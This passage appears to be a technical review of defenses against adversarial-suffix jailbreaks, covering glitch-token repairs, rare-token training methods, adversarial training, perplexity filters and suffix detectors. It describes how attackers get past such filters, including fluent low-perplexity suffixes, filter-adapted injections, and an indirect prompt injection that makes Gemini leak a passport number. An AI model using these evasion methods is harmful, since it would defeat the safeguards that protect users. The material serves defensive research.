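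GlitchCleaner's drop is more likely due to how Fan and colleagues scored it. They appear to have tested the adapter on the same tokens and prompt wording they trained it on, so the 87% may partly reflect memorized answers. Tang and colleagues were also comparing their own new method with rival methods that they had to adapt to new models, and the rival methods' developers might have got better results with them.

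The speed measurements differ even more. Fan and colleagues found that a simple version of GlitchProber slowed Llama-2-7B-chat from 66 tokens per second to 12, a drop of 82%, while Tang and colleagues measured a delay of about 9%. Most of the difference probably comes from how the method was programmed, since the correction itself requires little arithmetic. GlitchPatch is therefore faster than GlitchProber, but it is hard to say by how much.

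### Filtering special chat tokens

Chat models also have special tokens that users should never be able to send, such as the markers that separate turns. Most of these aren't undertrained, but they are still a risk. If the tokenizer converts typed text into a real marker, a user can write something that looks to the model like an instruction from the developer or the start of its own reply.

As a precaution, providers usually add the markers themselves and keep them out of the user's message. They can delete any text that matches a marker or encode it as ordinary characters. Encoding it is usually better because a programmer who asks about chat formats still gets a sensible answer. Either method also keeps users from reaching the reserved placeholders in many vocabularies, which really are undertrained.

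This filter and the glitch-token repairs cover different tokens. Fan and colleagues leave special tokens out of their list, and GlitchPatch never uses one in a replacement. Filtering is worth doing, but it doesn't protect a model completely. *MetaBreak* (2025) found that ordinary tokens with similar embeddings can partly stand in for the special ones. A filter for complete markers also isn't designed to catch fragments of them, like the one that recurs in Geiping and colleagues' attack strings.

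### Adversarial suffixes on a repaired model

The evidence that these repairs improve safety comes from tests with inserted glitch tokens. In the *GlitchPatch* test, the best repair removed about three quarters of the unsafe outputs. The result is useful to providers because inserting such tokens takes no skill and can even happen by accident. But random insertion is a weak attack, and nobody in that test adjusted the input to suit the repaired model.

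A search chooses every token in an adversarial suffix for its effect on a particular model, so researchers would have to run the search again on a repaired model to find out whether the repair protects against suffixes. The *GlitchProber*, *GlitchCleaner* and *GlitchPatch* papers report no such test.

Trying old suffixes on a repaired model would be easier, but the result could be very misleading. GlitchPatch successfully replaces 18,722 of the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, or 14.6%. If a 20-token suffix drew its tokens evenly from the vocabulary, the chance that it contained at least one of them would be

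$$1 - (1 - 0.146)^{20} \approx 0.96$$

(The true figure could be higher or lower, since GCG usually works with a restricted set of tokens and doesn't choose evenly.) Almost every old suffix would then reach the model in a different form from the one the search optimized. Optimized prompts are so fragile that most old suffixes would probably stop working even if their glitch tokens had contributed nothing.

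A fair test would therefore need a control that re-encodes the same number of normal tokens. If the suffixes failed just as often in the control, the protection would come from disturbing the string, not from repairing glitch tokens.

A new search wouldn't have this problem, because it would keep only the swaps that work on the repaired model. It would also have plenty of tokens to choose from. GlitchPatch leaves about 109,500 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B unchanged, and Geiping and colleagues found working attack strings with far smaller sets. To give lasting protection, repair would have to make the search much harder in some other way, and there is little reason to expect that from any of the four methods. GlitchEdit, for instance, puts some new embeddings in the table, but the search can use the gradient exactly as before.

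GlitchCleaner's gate depends on the input, so anyone can switch on its repair component by including a listed token in a prompt. The component then acts on the whole prompt, though Fan and colleagues trained it to repeat strings, not to refuse requests. It could make refusals more or less likely, and an adversarial search on the repaired model might find inputs that use it to avoid refusals.

How much a repair helps also depends on who runs the model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can apply GlitchPatch to every request, but if the weights are public, an attacker can run the model without the patch. Suffixes found on the unpatched model might or might not work against a patched service, and this would be worth testing separately.

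The most informative experiment would run the same suffix search for the same number of steps on three versions of an open chat model: the original, one with its glitch tokens repaired, and one in which GlitchPatch's procedure replaces an equal number of normal tokens. A judge would score the replies for harmful content. If attacks succeeded less often only on the repaired version, this would be good evidence that glitch tokens help the search. If they succeeded about equally often on all three, providers would still have good reason to repair glitch tokens to improve reliability, but they shouldn't count the repair as a defense against suffixes.

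## Can training give rare tokens safer embeddings?

Several training methods give rare tokens better embeddings, but their developers tested them on language quality or training stability, not on jailbreaks. Of the methods below, only adversarial training has results against adversarial suffixes. It teaches a model to refuse even when a suffix is present, and in the study described here it did not change the embeddings.

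| Method | What it changes | Largest model trained | What the tests measured | Tested on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive gradient gating (2021) | Updates to rare tokens' embeddings | GPT-2 medium | Language quality | No |
| Syntactic smoothing (2024) | Which tokens each example trains | A small 8-layer model | Grammar and language tasks | No |
| Coupled Adam (2025) | Step sizes for embeddings | 2.6 billion parameters | Language quality | No |
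| Output embedding centering (2026) | The average output embedding | 221 million parameters | Training stability | No |
| Random splitting (from 2018) | How training text is split | 1 billion parameters | Accuracy | No |
| Short-suffix adversarial training (2025) | The response to an attack | 8 billion parameters | Attack success rate | Yes |

### Weakening the push on rare embeddings

Training pushes a rare token's output embedding away whenever another token is correct. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) found that the resulting crowding spreads to other tokens. When they trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia text, the embeddings of the rarest 20% of tokens bunched together first, and the rest followed.

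To measure the spread of the embeddings $w_i$, they used an isotropy score:

$$I(W) = \frac{\min_a Z(a)}{\max_a Z(a)}, \qquad Z(a) = \sum_i e^{w_i \cdot a}$$

Here $a$ is a vector of length 1. A score of 1 means the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, and a score near 0 means they are clustered on one side.

When Yu and colleagues froze the rare embeddings at their random starting values, isotropy rose from 0.29 to 0.74. But perplexity on rare tokens also rose, from 814 to 3,018, because the model could no longer learn anything about them. A good isotropy score therefore doesn't show that rare tokens are well trained.

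Adaptive gradient gating keeps the updates that teach the model when a rare token is correct and weakens the push when it isn't. If token $k$ appeared $a_k$ times in the last $K$ training steps, the method multiplies the push by

$$g_k = \frac{a_k}{K}$$

whenever this ratio is below a small threshold. A token that appeared 100 times in 10,000 steps gets 1% of the usual push. (A second gate limits the push that the very rarest tokens get from other rare tokens.)

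In a model with GPT-2 medium's architecture, the method cut perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75 and raised isotropy from 0.38 to 0.81. Perplexity on frequent tokens barely changed. The model also predicted 345 different rare tokens on the test text, up from 91.

The method can't help a token that never occurs. Its $a_k$ is zero, so the gate blocks the push completely and the embedding stays near its random starting value. The token would still be meaningless, and it would probably be harder to find, because Land and Bartolo's test for shared embedding tables looks for the direction in which unused tokens drift together, and this token would barely move.

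### Sharing the training signal

Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) used syntactic smoothing in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*. Normally, each training example raises the probability of one correct token. Syntactic smoothing spreads part of that increase to tokens with a similar grammatical role, so a rare verb's embedding gets some training signal whenever a common verb is correct.

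The method first counts how often each token occurs as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The similarity $s(i,j)$ of two tokens depends on how closely these counts match. If $j$ is the correct token, the target probability for token $i$ is

$$t_i = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if } i = j \\[4pt] \alpha\,\dfrac{s(i,j)}{\sum_{k \neq j} s(k,j)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, half the signal goes to the correct token and the other half to similar ones.

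The researchers trained a small model on about 10 million words and tested how well it could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The ordinary model was 9.8 percentage points more accurate when the grammatical sentence had the more common words. Smoothing reduced this gap to −0.2 points. Anisotropy, measured here as the average similarity between the hidden states of random words, fell from 51.3 to 33.8.

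Ordinary label smoothing, which spreads the same share of the signal evenly over the vocabulary, achieved much of the benefit without using grammar, reducing the gap to 2.7 points and anisotropy to 40.3. The grammatical version also teaches only a token's role, so a model could learn that an unfamiliar word is a verb without learning what it means. Tokens that never occur have no part-of-speech counts, so the method has no basis for giving them any share of the signal.

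### Successors at larger scale

Later work traced part of the crowding to Adam, the optimizer that developers use to train most language models. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of how large recent gradients have been. For a given token $i$, the effective step size is

$$\eta_i = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $v_i$ is the running average of the squared gradient and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found that $v_i$ is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. A token that is 100 times rarer therefore gets steps about 10 times as large for the same gradient. This magnifies the push on rare tokens and moves the whole cloud of embeddings away from the origin.

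Coupled Adam replaces each $v_i$ with the average over the vocabulary, so every token gets the same step size. The table shows the results for models with 2.6 billion parameters.

| Training tokens | Optimizer | Isotropy | Test loss | Average task accuracy | Correlation of embedding length with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion | Adam | 0.51 | 2.257 | 45.1% | −0.44 |
| 52 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.86 | 2.273 | 44.1% | 0.74 |
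| 210 billion | Adam | 0.34 | 2.131 | 49.0% | −0.52 |
| 210 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.65 | 2.129 | 49.2% | 0.69 |

The embeddings were much more evenly spread in both cases, but the model was slightly worse with less data and about equal with more. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences in loss and accuracy could be due to chance.

The last column shows that common tokens tended to have shorter embeddings than rare ones with ordinary Adam, and that Coupled Adam reversed this. GCG tends to favor long embeddings, so the reversal might make it try common tokens more often. But part of the reversal may come from removing a component that all the embeddings share. That component adds the same amount to every token's score at a given position, so removing it wouldn't change GCG's ranking.

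Output embedding centering removes only this shared component. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtract the average output embedding from every output embedding after each training step. They designed this to keep the model's scores from growing so large that rounding errors destabilize training, and it worked well in models of up to 221 million parameters. Subtracting the same vector from every output embedding leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the model learns nothing about rare tokens from the operation itself.

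Adam can also make individual rare tokens too improbable, which centering doesn't fix. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, explains that the running estimate is largest just after a token appears. This shrinks the upward update for that appearance. The estimate then decays while the token is absent, which magnifies the downward updates. For a simplified optimizer and a token that appears at regular intervals, the probability settles at about this fraction of the token's true frequency:

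$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2} - 1)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the length of the optimizer's memory. With a memory of 20 steps, a token that appears every 20 steps gets about 77% of the probability it should, and one that appears every 100 steps gets about 22%.

In Kar's small language model, rare tokens typically got about 7% of their true frequency with this setting. A memory of 1,000 steps raised the figure to about 94%, and Coupled Adam raised it to about 84%. It is still unknown whether the effect is measurable in large models. Pretraining batches contain millions of tokens, so only extremely rare tokens should be affected, but fine-tuning with small batches could affect much more of the vocabulary.

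All these methods work mainly on the output side, so in models with separate input and output embedding tables, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, they don't directly improve the input embeddings the model uses to read a suffix.

### Varying how text is split

Changing how the tokenizer splits the training text does affect the input embeddings, because previously absent tokens start to appear. *StochasTok*, a 2025 paper, describes the two main older methods and proposes a new one. Subword regularization (2018) samples among possible splits according to their probability under a particular kind of tokenizer. BPE-dropout (2020) randomly skips some of BPE's merges. The new method, also called StochasTok, randomly splits the tokens a tokenizer has produced into smaller ones, so it works with any tokenizer.

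BPE-dropout should help with leftover fragments such as "rastructure", which Qwen's tokenizer normally merges into "Infrastructure". If training skips each merge 5% of the time, it skips the last one in up to about one in twenty occurrences of the word, and the model then trains on "rastructure" as a separate token. The method can't help with " SolidGoldMagikarp" if that string is missing from the training text. It also can't train reserved placeholders or bytes that valid text never contains.

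Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, tested BPE-dropout on BERT models in six languages, including Kiswahili and isiXhosa. Using it in both pretraining and fine-tuning usually gave the best results. When data was limited, using it only in fine-tuning could be worse than not using it at all. The gains were largest where data was scarce, so they may be smaller for models trained on trillions of tokens. Undertrained tokens might still benefit, because they are scarce even in huge datasets, but the study didn't measure them separately.

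Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested whether such training helps models read unusual splits. A one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned in the normal way on word and letter puzzles, lost 29.8% of its accuracy when they split the test questions at random. After fine-tuning on varied splits, random splitting barely changed the model's accuracy, and it did no worse on normally split text. They also searched for the most damaging splits, and training on uniformly sampled splits protected against these better than StochasTok did. These attacks made models answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, which is a different failure from answering a harmful request.

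Larger chat models already read unusual splits fairly well without this training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks with the text split at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
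| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Accuracy even improved on some tasks. Splitting code into characters raised Llama's accuracy at describing the code from 69% to 83%, and grouping digits from the right raised its accuracy on ten-digit arithmetic from 37% to 70%.

This ability seems to come from instruction tuning. Base models given text split into characters wrote mostly nonsense, though it sometimes showed that they had understood the question. Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds of model perceive the text as misspelled, but that base models continue in the same style while instruction-tuned models have learned to answer in their own. These results are encouraging for repairs such as GlitchPatch, which depend on a model reading a familiar string in unfamiliar pieces. They don't show how well models handle undertrained pieces, because the benchmarks mix them with well-trained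 ones.

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that safety training can be weaker on such splits. Developers could vary the splits during safety training too, but the benefit is unknown because Steger and colleagues measured accuracy, not refusals.

### Training on the attack itself

Adversarial training doesn't try to improve any particular token. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used GCG to generate suffixes during training and taught the model to refuse the requests that contained them. They minimized

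$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_{\text{harmful}}, s)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y_{\text{answer}} \mid x_{\text{normal}})\right]$$

where $s$ is the adversarial suffix. The first part rewards refusing under attack, and the second rewards answering ordinary requests well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The study covered five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Training changed only the parts of the attention heads that determine how much attention each position gets. The token embeddings stayed the same, so any gain in safety came without repairing undertrained tokens. Fu and colleagues limited the training this way to save computation, but the choice also fits the evidence that suffixes work partly by taking over attention.

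Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but generating them for training is expensive. Fu and colleagues therefore asked how short the training suffixes could be. For a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, they proved an upper limit on the error under attack that depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where the two values of $M$ are the lengths of the adversarial part in testing and training. If the same rule holds for language models, training on 20-token suffixes should work about as well against 120-token attacks as training on 10-token suffixes does against 30-token ones.

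The experiments roughly support this for GCG. The researchers trained models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120, and had a language model judge the replies to 100 harmful requests. The correlation between the ratio and the attack success rate was above 0.7 in all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including against 120-token suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

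The rule was less reliable for other suffix searches. Two of them almost never worked after training, so there was little variation to explain. For two others, the correlation was clear in some models and absent in others. In Llama 3, it was 0.26 for one search and zero for the other. Training still helped in those cases, but the searches still succeeded up to 50% of the time.

The trained models also became somewhat less useful. Their answers were still about as good as those of text-davinci-003 or better, but that is a low standard for a model released in 2024.

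Fu and colleagues also tried two readable attacks on Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, from 76% for Vicuna and 89% for Qwen2.5 to zero. The success rate of PAIR, which has another language model write the jailbreak, fell from 84% to 42% for Vicuna and from 71% to 25% for Qwen2.5. Training on longer suffixes did not consistently reduce PAIR's success rate further, and with 50 tokens the rate for Vicuna was back up to 55%.

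## How well do perplexity filters catch adversarial suffixes?

Perplexity filters catch almost all ordinary GCG suffixes, but they miss suffixes that read like normal text and flag some harmless prompts. A filter checks each prompt before the model answers and blocks those whose text is too improbable under a language model. Text can be improbable without containing rare or undertrained tokens, so we can't infer much from a filter's success about whether those tokens make suffixes work.

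### What perplexity measures

To score a prompt of $n$ tokens, a language model reads it and gives each token $x_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 has a surprise of 9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise.

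Perplexity depends on each token's probability in context, so common tokens in a senseless order get a high perplexity. Shuffling the words of a sentence doesn't change how common each word is, but it makes most of them very hard to predict. A rare token can also be easy to predict, for example when it is the second half of an unusual name that the text has already mentioned.

A model usually gives a severely undertrained token a very low probability, because training lowers the scores of tokens that are never correct. But one such token barely raises the perplexity of a long prompt. If 199 tokens have an average surprisal of 3 nats, adding one with 18 nats (a probability of about 1 in 66 million) raises the perplexity only from 20 to 22. Some filters score prompts with a separate model, whose tokenizer may split the same string into common tokens.

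A GCG suffix is easier to detect because most of its tokens are surprising, but ordinary text before it lowers the prompt's average perplexity. If 20 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each precede 20 suffix tokens at 9 nats each, the average is 6 nats per token and the perplexity is about 403. With 180 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the average falls to 3.6 nats and the perplexity to about 37, not far above the perplexity of about 20 for the ordinary text alone.

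Windowed filters avoid this dilution by computing the perplexity of short stretches of text and flagging the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. A 10-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100, however long the rest of the prompt is. A window that contains the single undertrained token from the earlier example and nine ordinary tokens has a perplexity of only 90, so even windowed filters detect isolated glitch tokens poorly.

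The 9 nats in the example are realistic. Mu and colleagues scored 600 suffixes with GPT-2 and found a median perplexity of 4,583.5 for standard GCG, or about 8.4 nats per token. Pruning the low-impact tokens lowered the median by 24%, to 3,486.4. That is a drop of only 0.3 nats per token, and the pruned suffixes are still far more surprising than ordinary text.

In one idealized case, perplexity is the best possible test. Suppose a text comes either from the scoring model itself or from uniform random draws from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The evidence for the first source over the second is

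$$\log\frac{P_{\text{model}}(x)}{P_{\text{random}}(x)} = n\left(\log V - \log \text{PPL}(x)\right)$$

No statistic can separate uniformly random tokens from text sampled from a language model better than perplexity under that model, because for a given length the likelihood ratio between the two sources depends only on perplexity. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) makes this point about model fingerprints, which are secret prompts that let a developer recognize a copy of its model. In the study, perplexity almost perfectly separated 128 fingerprints made with a GCG-based method from real users' chatbot queries. But the argument applies only to random text, and an attacker can use a suffix that doesn't resemble it.

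### The first filters

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a plain perplexity filter and one with a 10-token window on five small chat models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench, so that none of these requests would trigger the filter without a suffix. The windowed filter caught every GCG suffix. The plain filter caught all of them for four models and missed 1% for ChatGLM.

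Both filters were too strict for everyday use. On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from about 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16% with Guanaco. The choice of threshold probably explains some of these false positives, because AdvBench requests are mostly plain English sentences and ordinary instructions are more varied.

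Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of GCG attacks on Vicuna-7B with that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. The rest were above 200, except those that still consisted of the exclamation marks GCG starts from. Some ordinary prompts had perplexities about ten times as high as the attacks, but most of these were very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length.

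The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. Its published scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. That low rate may not hold for other attacks, because all the GCG prompts came from the same search on the same model and therefore had similar lengths. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, because they had about the same perplexity as normal text.

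### False alarms

Short prompts cause many false alarms because a single token can dominate the average. One token at 18 nats among four ordinary ones gives a perplexity of 403, the same as the 20-token suffix in the first example. In a real example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, but misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, enough to exceed a threshold of 1,000.

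Code, web addresses, mathematics and text in languages that are rare in the scoring model's training data can also have high perplexity. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, so a filter based on it is likely to block harmless prompts more often when they are in other languages. A scoring model with broader training should reduce this problem. Raising the threshold would also help, but the filter would then miss more attacks.

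Even a low false positive rate can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches.

Instead of rejecting flagged prompts, a provider can paraphrase them, which usually removes the suffix. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase every prompt, attack success on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix, and on Guanaco from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without one. The quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by about 10%, or 15% for Guanaco, but paraphrasing only flagged prompts would leave answers to all other prompts unaffected.

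Retokenization was less effective. When Jain and colleagues randomly skipped 40% of the tokenizer's merges, attack success on Vicuna fell only to 52%. The change also made the model answer more harmful requests that had no suffix, 11% instead of 6%.

### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter on a different kind of attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar invitation that the model reads while doing a task for the user. In the main comparison of defenses, the instructions told Gemini 2.0 to put the user's passport number into a shared calendar event. The researchers set the filter to flag 1% of harmless texts, a rate they considered high.

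Two of the attacks, Actor Critic and TAP, write readable instructions. Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens to readable text. For each attack, the researchers reported the success rate of its best text, first when optimized against the undefended model and then when optimized against the filter. All the tests left out the additional safeguards in Google's public product.

| Attack | No defense | Filter, original texts | Filter, adapted texts |
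|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The filter did almost nothing against Beam Search, the one attack the researchers expected it to catch. Yet in their separate tests on the older Gemini 1.5, a similar filter detected 68% to 90% of Beam Search texts with at most 1% false alarms. With a 20-token window, it detected about 90% while flagging only 0.5% of harmless emails.

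The two results are compatible because the table counts only the best text, and an attacker who makes several needs only one to pass. A filter that catches 90% of texts will miss at least one of 15 about 79% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. A per-text detection rate can therefore make a filter seem much more protective than it is.

Adapting to the filter lowered the success rates of Beam Search and TAP. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defense made the search's feedback less useful. An attacker who knows about the filter can still use the original texts, so the lower success rates don't make the filter safer. The adapted texts took fewer queries to find than the original ones.

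### Suffixes that read like ordinary text

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that perplexity filters have made fluency a practical requirement for many attacks. In 2023, Jain and colleagues made GCG optimize for low perplexity as well as an affirmative opening to the model's reply. Most of the resulting suffixes could pass the plain filter, but attack success fell sharply. In the most successful setting, the suffixes worked 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. If these outcomes are independent, about one attack in six would both pass the filter and work.

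Jain and colleagues attributed this result to the search, which struggled to meet both goals at once, rather than to a need for strange tokens in suffixes. They warned that better searches might change the result, and later work supports them. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked text classifiers with suffixes built from tokens that a language model considers likely. The attack got past their perplexity filter on a random sample of inputs.

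*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) found suffixes for chat models that consist mostly of polite, helpful phrases. Typical examples have a perplexity of about 23, compared with 29,885 for a GCG suffix. Attackers no longer need much computation to find such low-perplexity suffixes. Finding eight for a model family took about two minutes on one GPU and less than 1% of the computation of a single GCG search.

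Sets of eight suffixes were tested on 13 open models, and a request counted as broken if any of the eight produced a harmful answer that stayed on topic. The filter applied a perplexity threshold of 1,000 to the whole prompt. The table also shows results when Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, checked the model's replies.

| Suffixes | No defense | Perplexity filter | Output classifier | Both |
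|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% | at most 1.0% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% | at most 6.1% |
| Fluent phrases | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% | about 17% |

The filter stopped nearly all the GCG attacks and almost none of the fluent ones. It also let through most strings of random characters. A random letter or digit is one of fewer than a hundred possibilities, so it is usually less surprising than a random word fragment from a large vocabulary.

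How well the filter blocked GCG depended on the scoring model. GCG's success rate was 1.0% when Li and Liu used Llama-3.2-1B and 13.9% when they used GPT-2 with the same threshold. Perplexities from different models aren't directly comparable, so a developer has to choose a new threshold whenever the scoring model changes.

These success rates include the effect of a short agreeable phrase at the end of every suffix. On its own, the phrase used with the GCG and random suffixes got harmful answers to about 35% of requests, averaged over the 13 models. The fluent suffixes succeeded on only 38% of requests to Qwen2.5-72B. On Claude Haiku 4.5, they succeeded on 5.4%, compared with 4.0% for an agreeable phrase alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

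Even so, the results show that a suffix doesn't need rare tokens to undo a refusal. Most of the fluent suffixes are ordinary words in a natural order, and those words must have appeared many times in the models' training data. One fluent suffix moved a model's hidden state away from the refusal direction 2.5 times as far as a random suffix did, so common tokens can produce at least one of the internal changes that researchers have linked to successful attacks. Rare tokens could still contribute to the strings that GCG finds, since GCG and the search for fluent suffixes may exploit different weaknesses.

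Perplexity filters show the same weakness against attacks on retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, had a language model write documents that lead such a system to give fluent but uninformative answers. They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial document has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

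Flagging high-perplexity documents gave an AUC of 0.548 for general factual questions, 0.760 for multi-step reasoning questions, and 0.197 for financial questions. In the financial data, the adversarial documents usually had lower perplexity than the real ones. Flagging low perplexity instead would raise the financial AUC to 0.803, but it would also penalize clear, conventional writing and work badly on the other two sets.

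An attack can raise a document's perplexity and still be hard to find in a varied collection. *Someone Hid It* (2026) reports that its attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered. In collections of around 50,000 documents, most of the altered ones still ranked below the 100 with the highest perplexity, so a filter that deleted those 100 would have missed most of them.

### Trained detectors and output classifiers

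A detector can learn from example suffixes instead of relying only on their perplexity. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses a model's next-token probabilities to judge each token separately. A provider could then remove the suspicious tokens and answer the rest of the prompt.

Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, use one small model to split the prompt into segments and a second to classify each segment as normal or adversarial, then delete the adversarial ones. They trained the classifier on ordinary instructions paired with suffixes from a collection of about 419,000. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 98.4% on new pairs of the same kind.

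They then attacked several chat models with 20 suffixes per request and counted an attack as successful if any suffix worked. The filter cut the success rate from 81% to 1.8% on Llama-2-7B and from 18% to 3.9% on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5 the rate fell from 92% to 17%, well above the "below 4%" in the paper's summary. In a smaller test of 50 requests on GPT-3.5, the filter cut the success rates of two attacks designed to get past perplexity filters from about 80% to 16% and 18%.

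The filter removed the whole suffix in only 76% of cases. In one failure, it left two ordinary words of the suffix, which were enough to make GPT-3.5 answer. The filter had deleted the gibberish, so rare tokens can't explain that jailbreak.

Khachaturov and Mullins found that the filter had little effect on normal use, changing scores by at most 1.5% on tests where the model writes an answer. Scores fell more, by 3% to 5%, on two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Both tests use unfinished sentences, which the filter may have mistaken for suffixes.

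The biggest uncertainty is how well the detector handles new kinds of suffixes. Its training examples and the main attacks in the test all came from GCG or from models trained to imitate it. Fluent suffixes have few of the odd patterns the detector learned to recognize, so it would probably miss many of them unless developers also trained it on fluent examples. An attacker could also search for suffixes that fool both the detector and the chat model, which the study didn't test.

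Output classifiers avoid part of this problem because they classify the model's reply, whatever the prompt looks like. In Li and Liu's test, Llama Guard 3 blocked 52% to 56% of the replies for each of the three kinds of suffix. It was less effective than the perplexity filter against GCG but far more effective against fluent suffixes. Using the two together gave the best results overall. The suffixes weren't optimized to produce replies that Llama Guard would miss, so an attacker who optimized for that might do better.

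In the Gemini tests, the strongest defense was a classifier that compared the user's request with the action the model was about to take, without the attacker's text in its input. The best attack succeeded against it 0.4% of the time with the original texts and 3.0% of the time with adapted ones. But the classifier depends on a clear mismatch between the request and the action. If a user asks the model to forward some emails and the attacker changes only the recipient, the action can still seem reasonable.

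Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, studied how well checking the output can work. They defined an unsafe reply as any reply containing the word "purple", so that no defense could fail because of a vague definition. Every fine-tuning and prompt-processing defense they tried failed against adaptive attacks. A filter that searched the output for "purple" withstood them, because no prompt could change what counted as a violation. Real harm has no such exact test, and an attacker can aim for harmful replies that an output classifier's definition leaves out.
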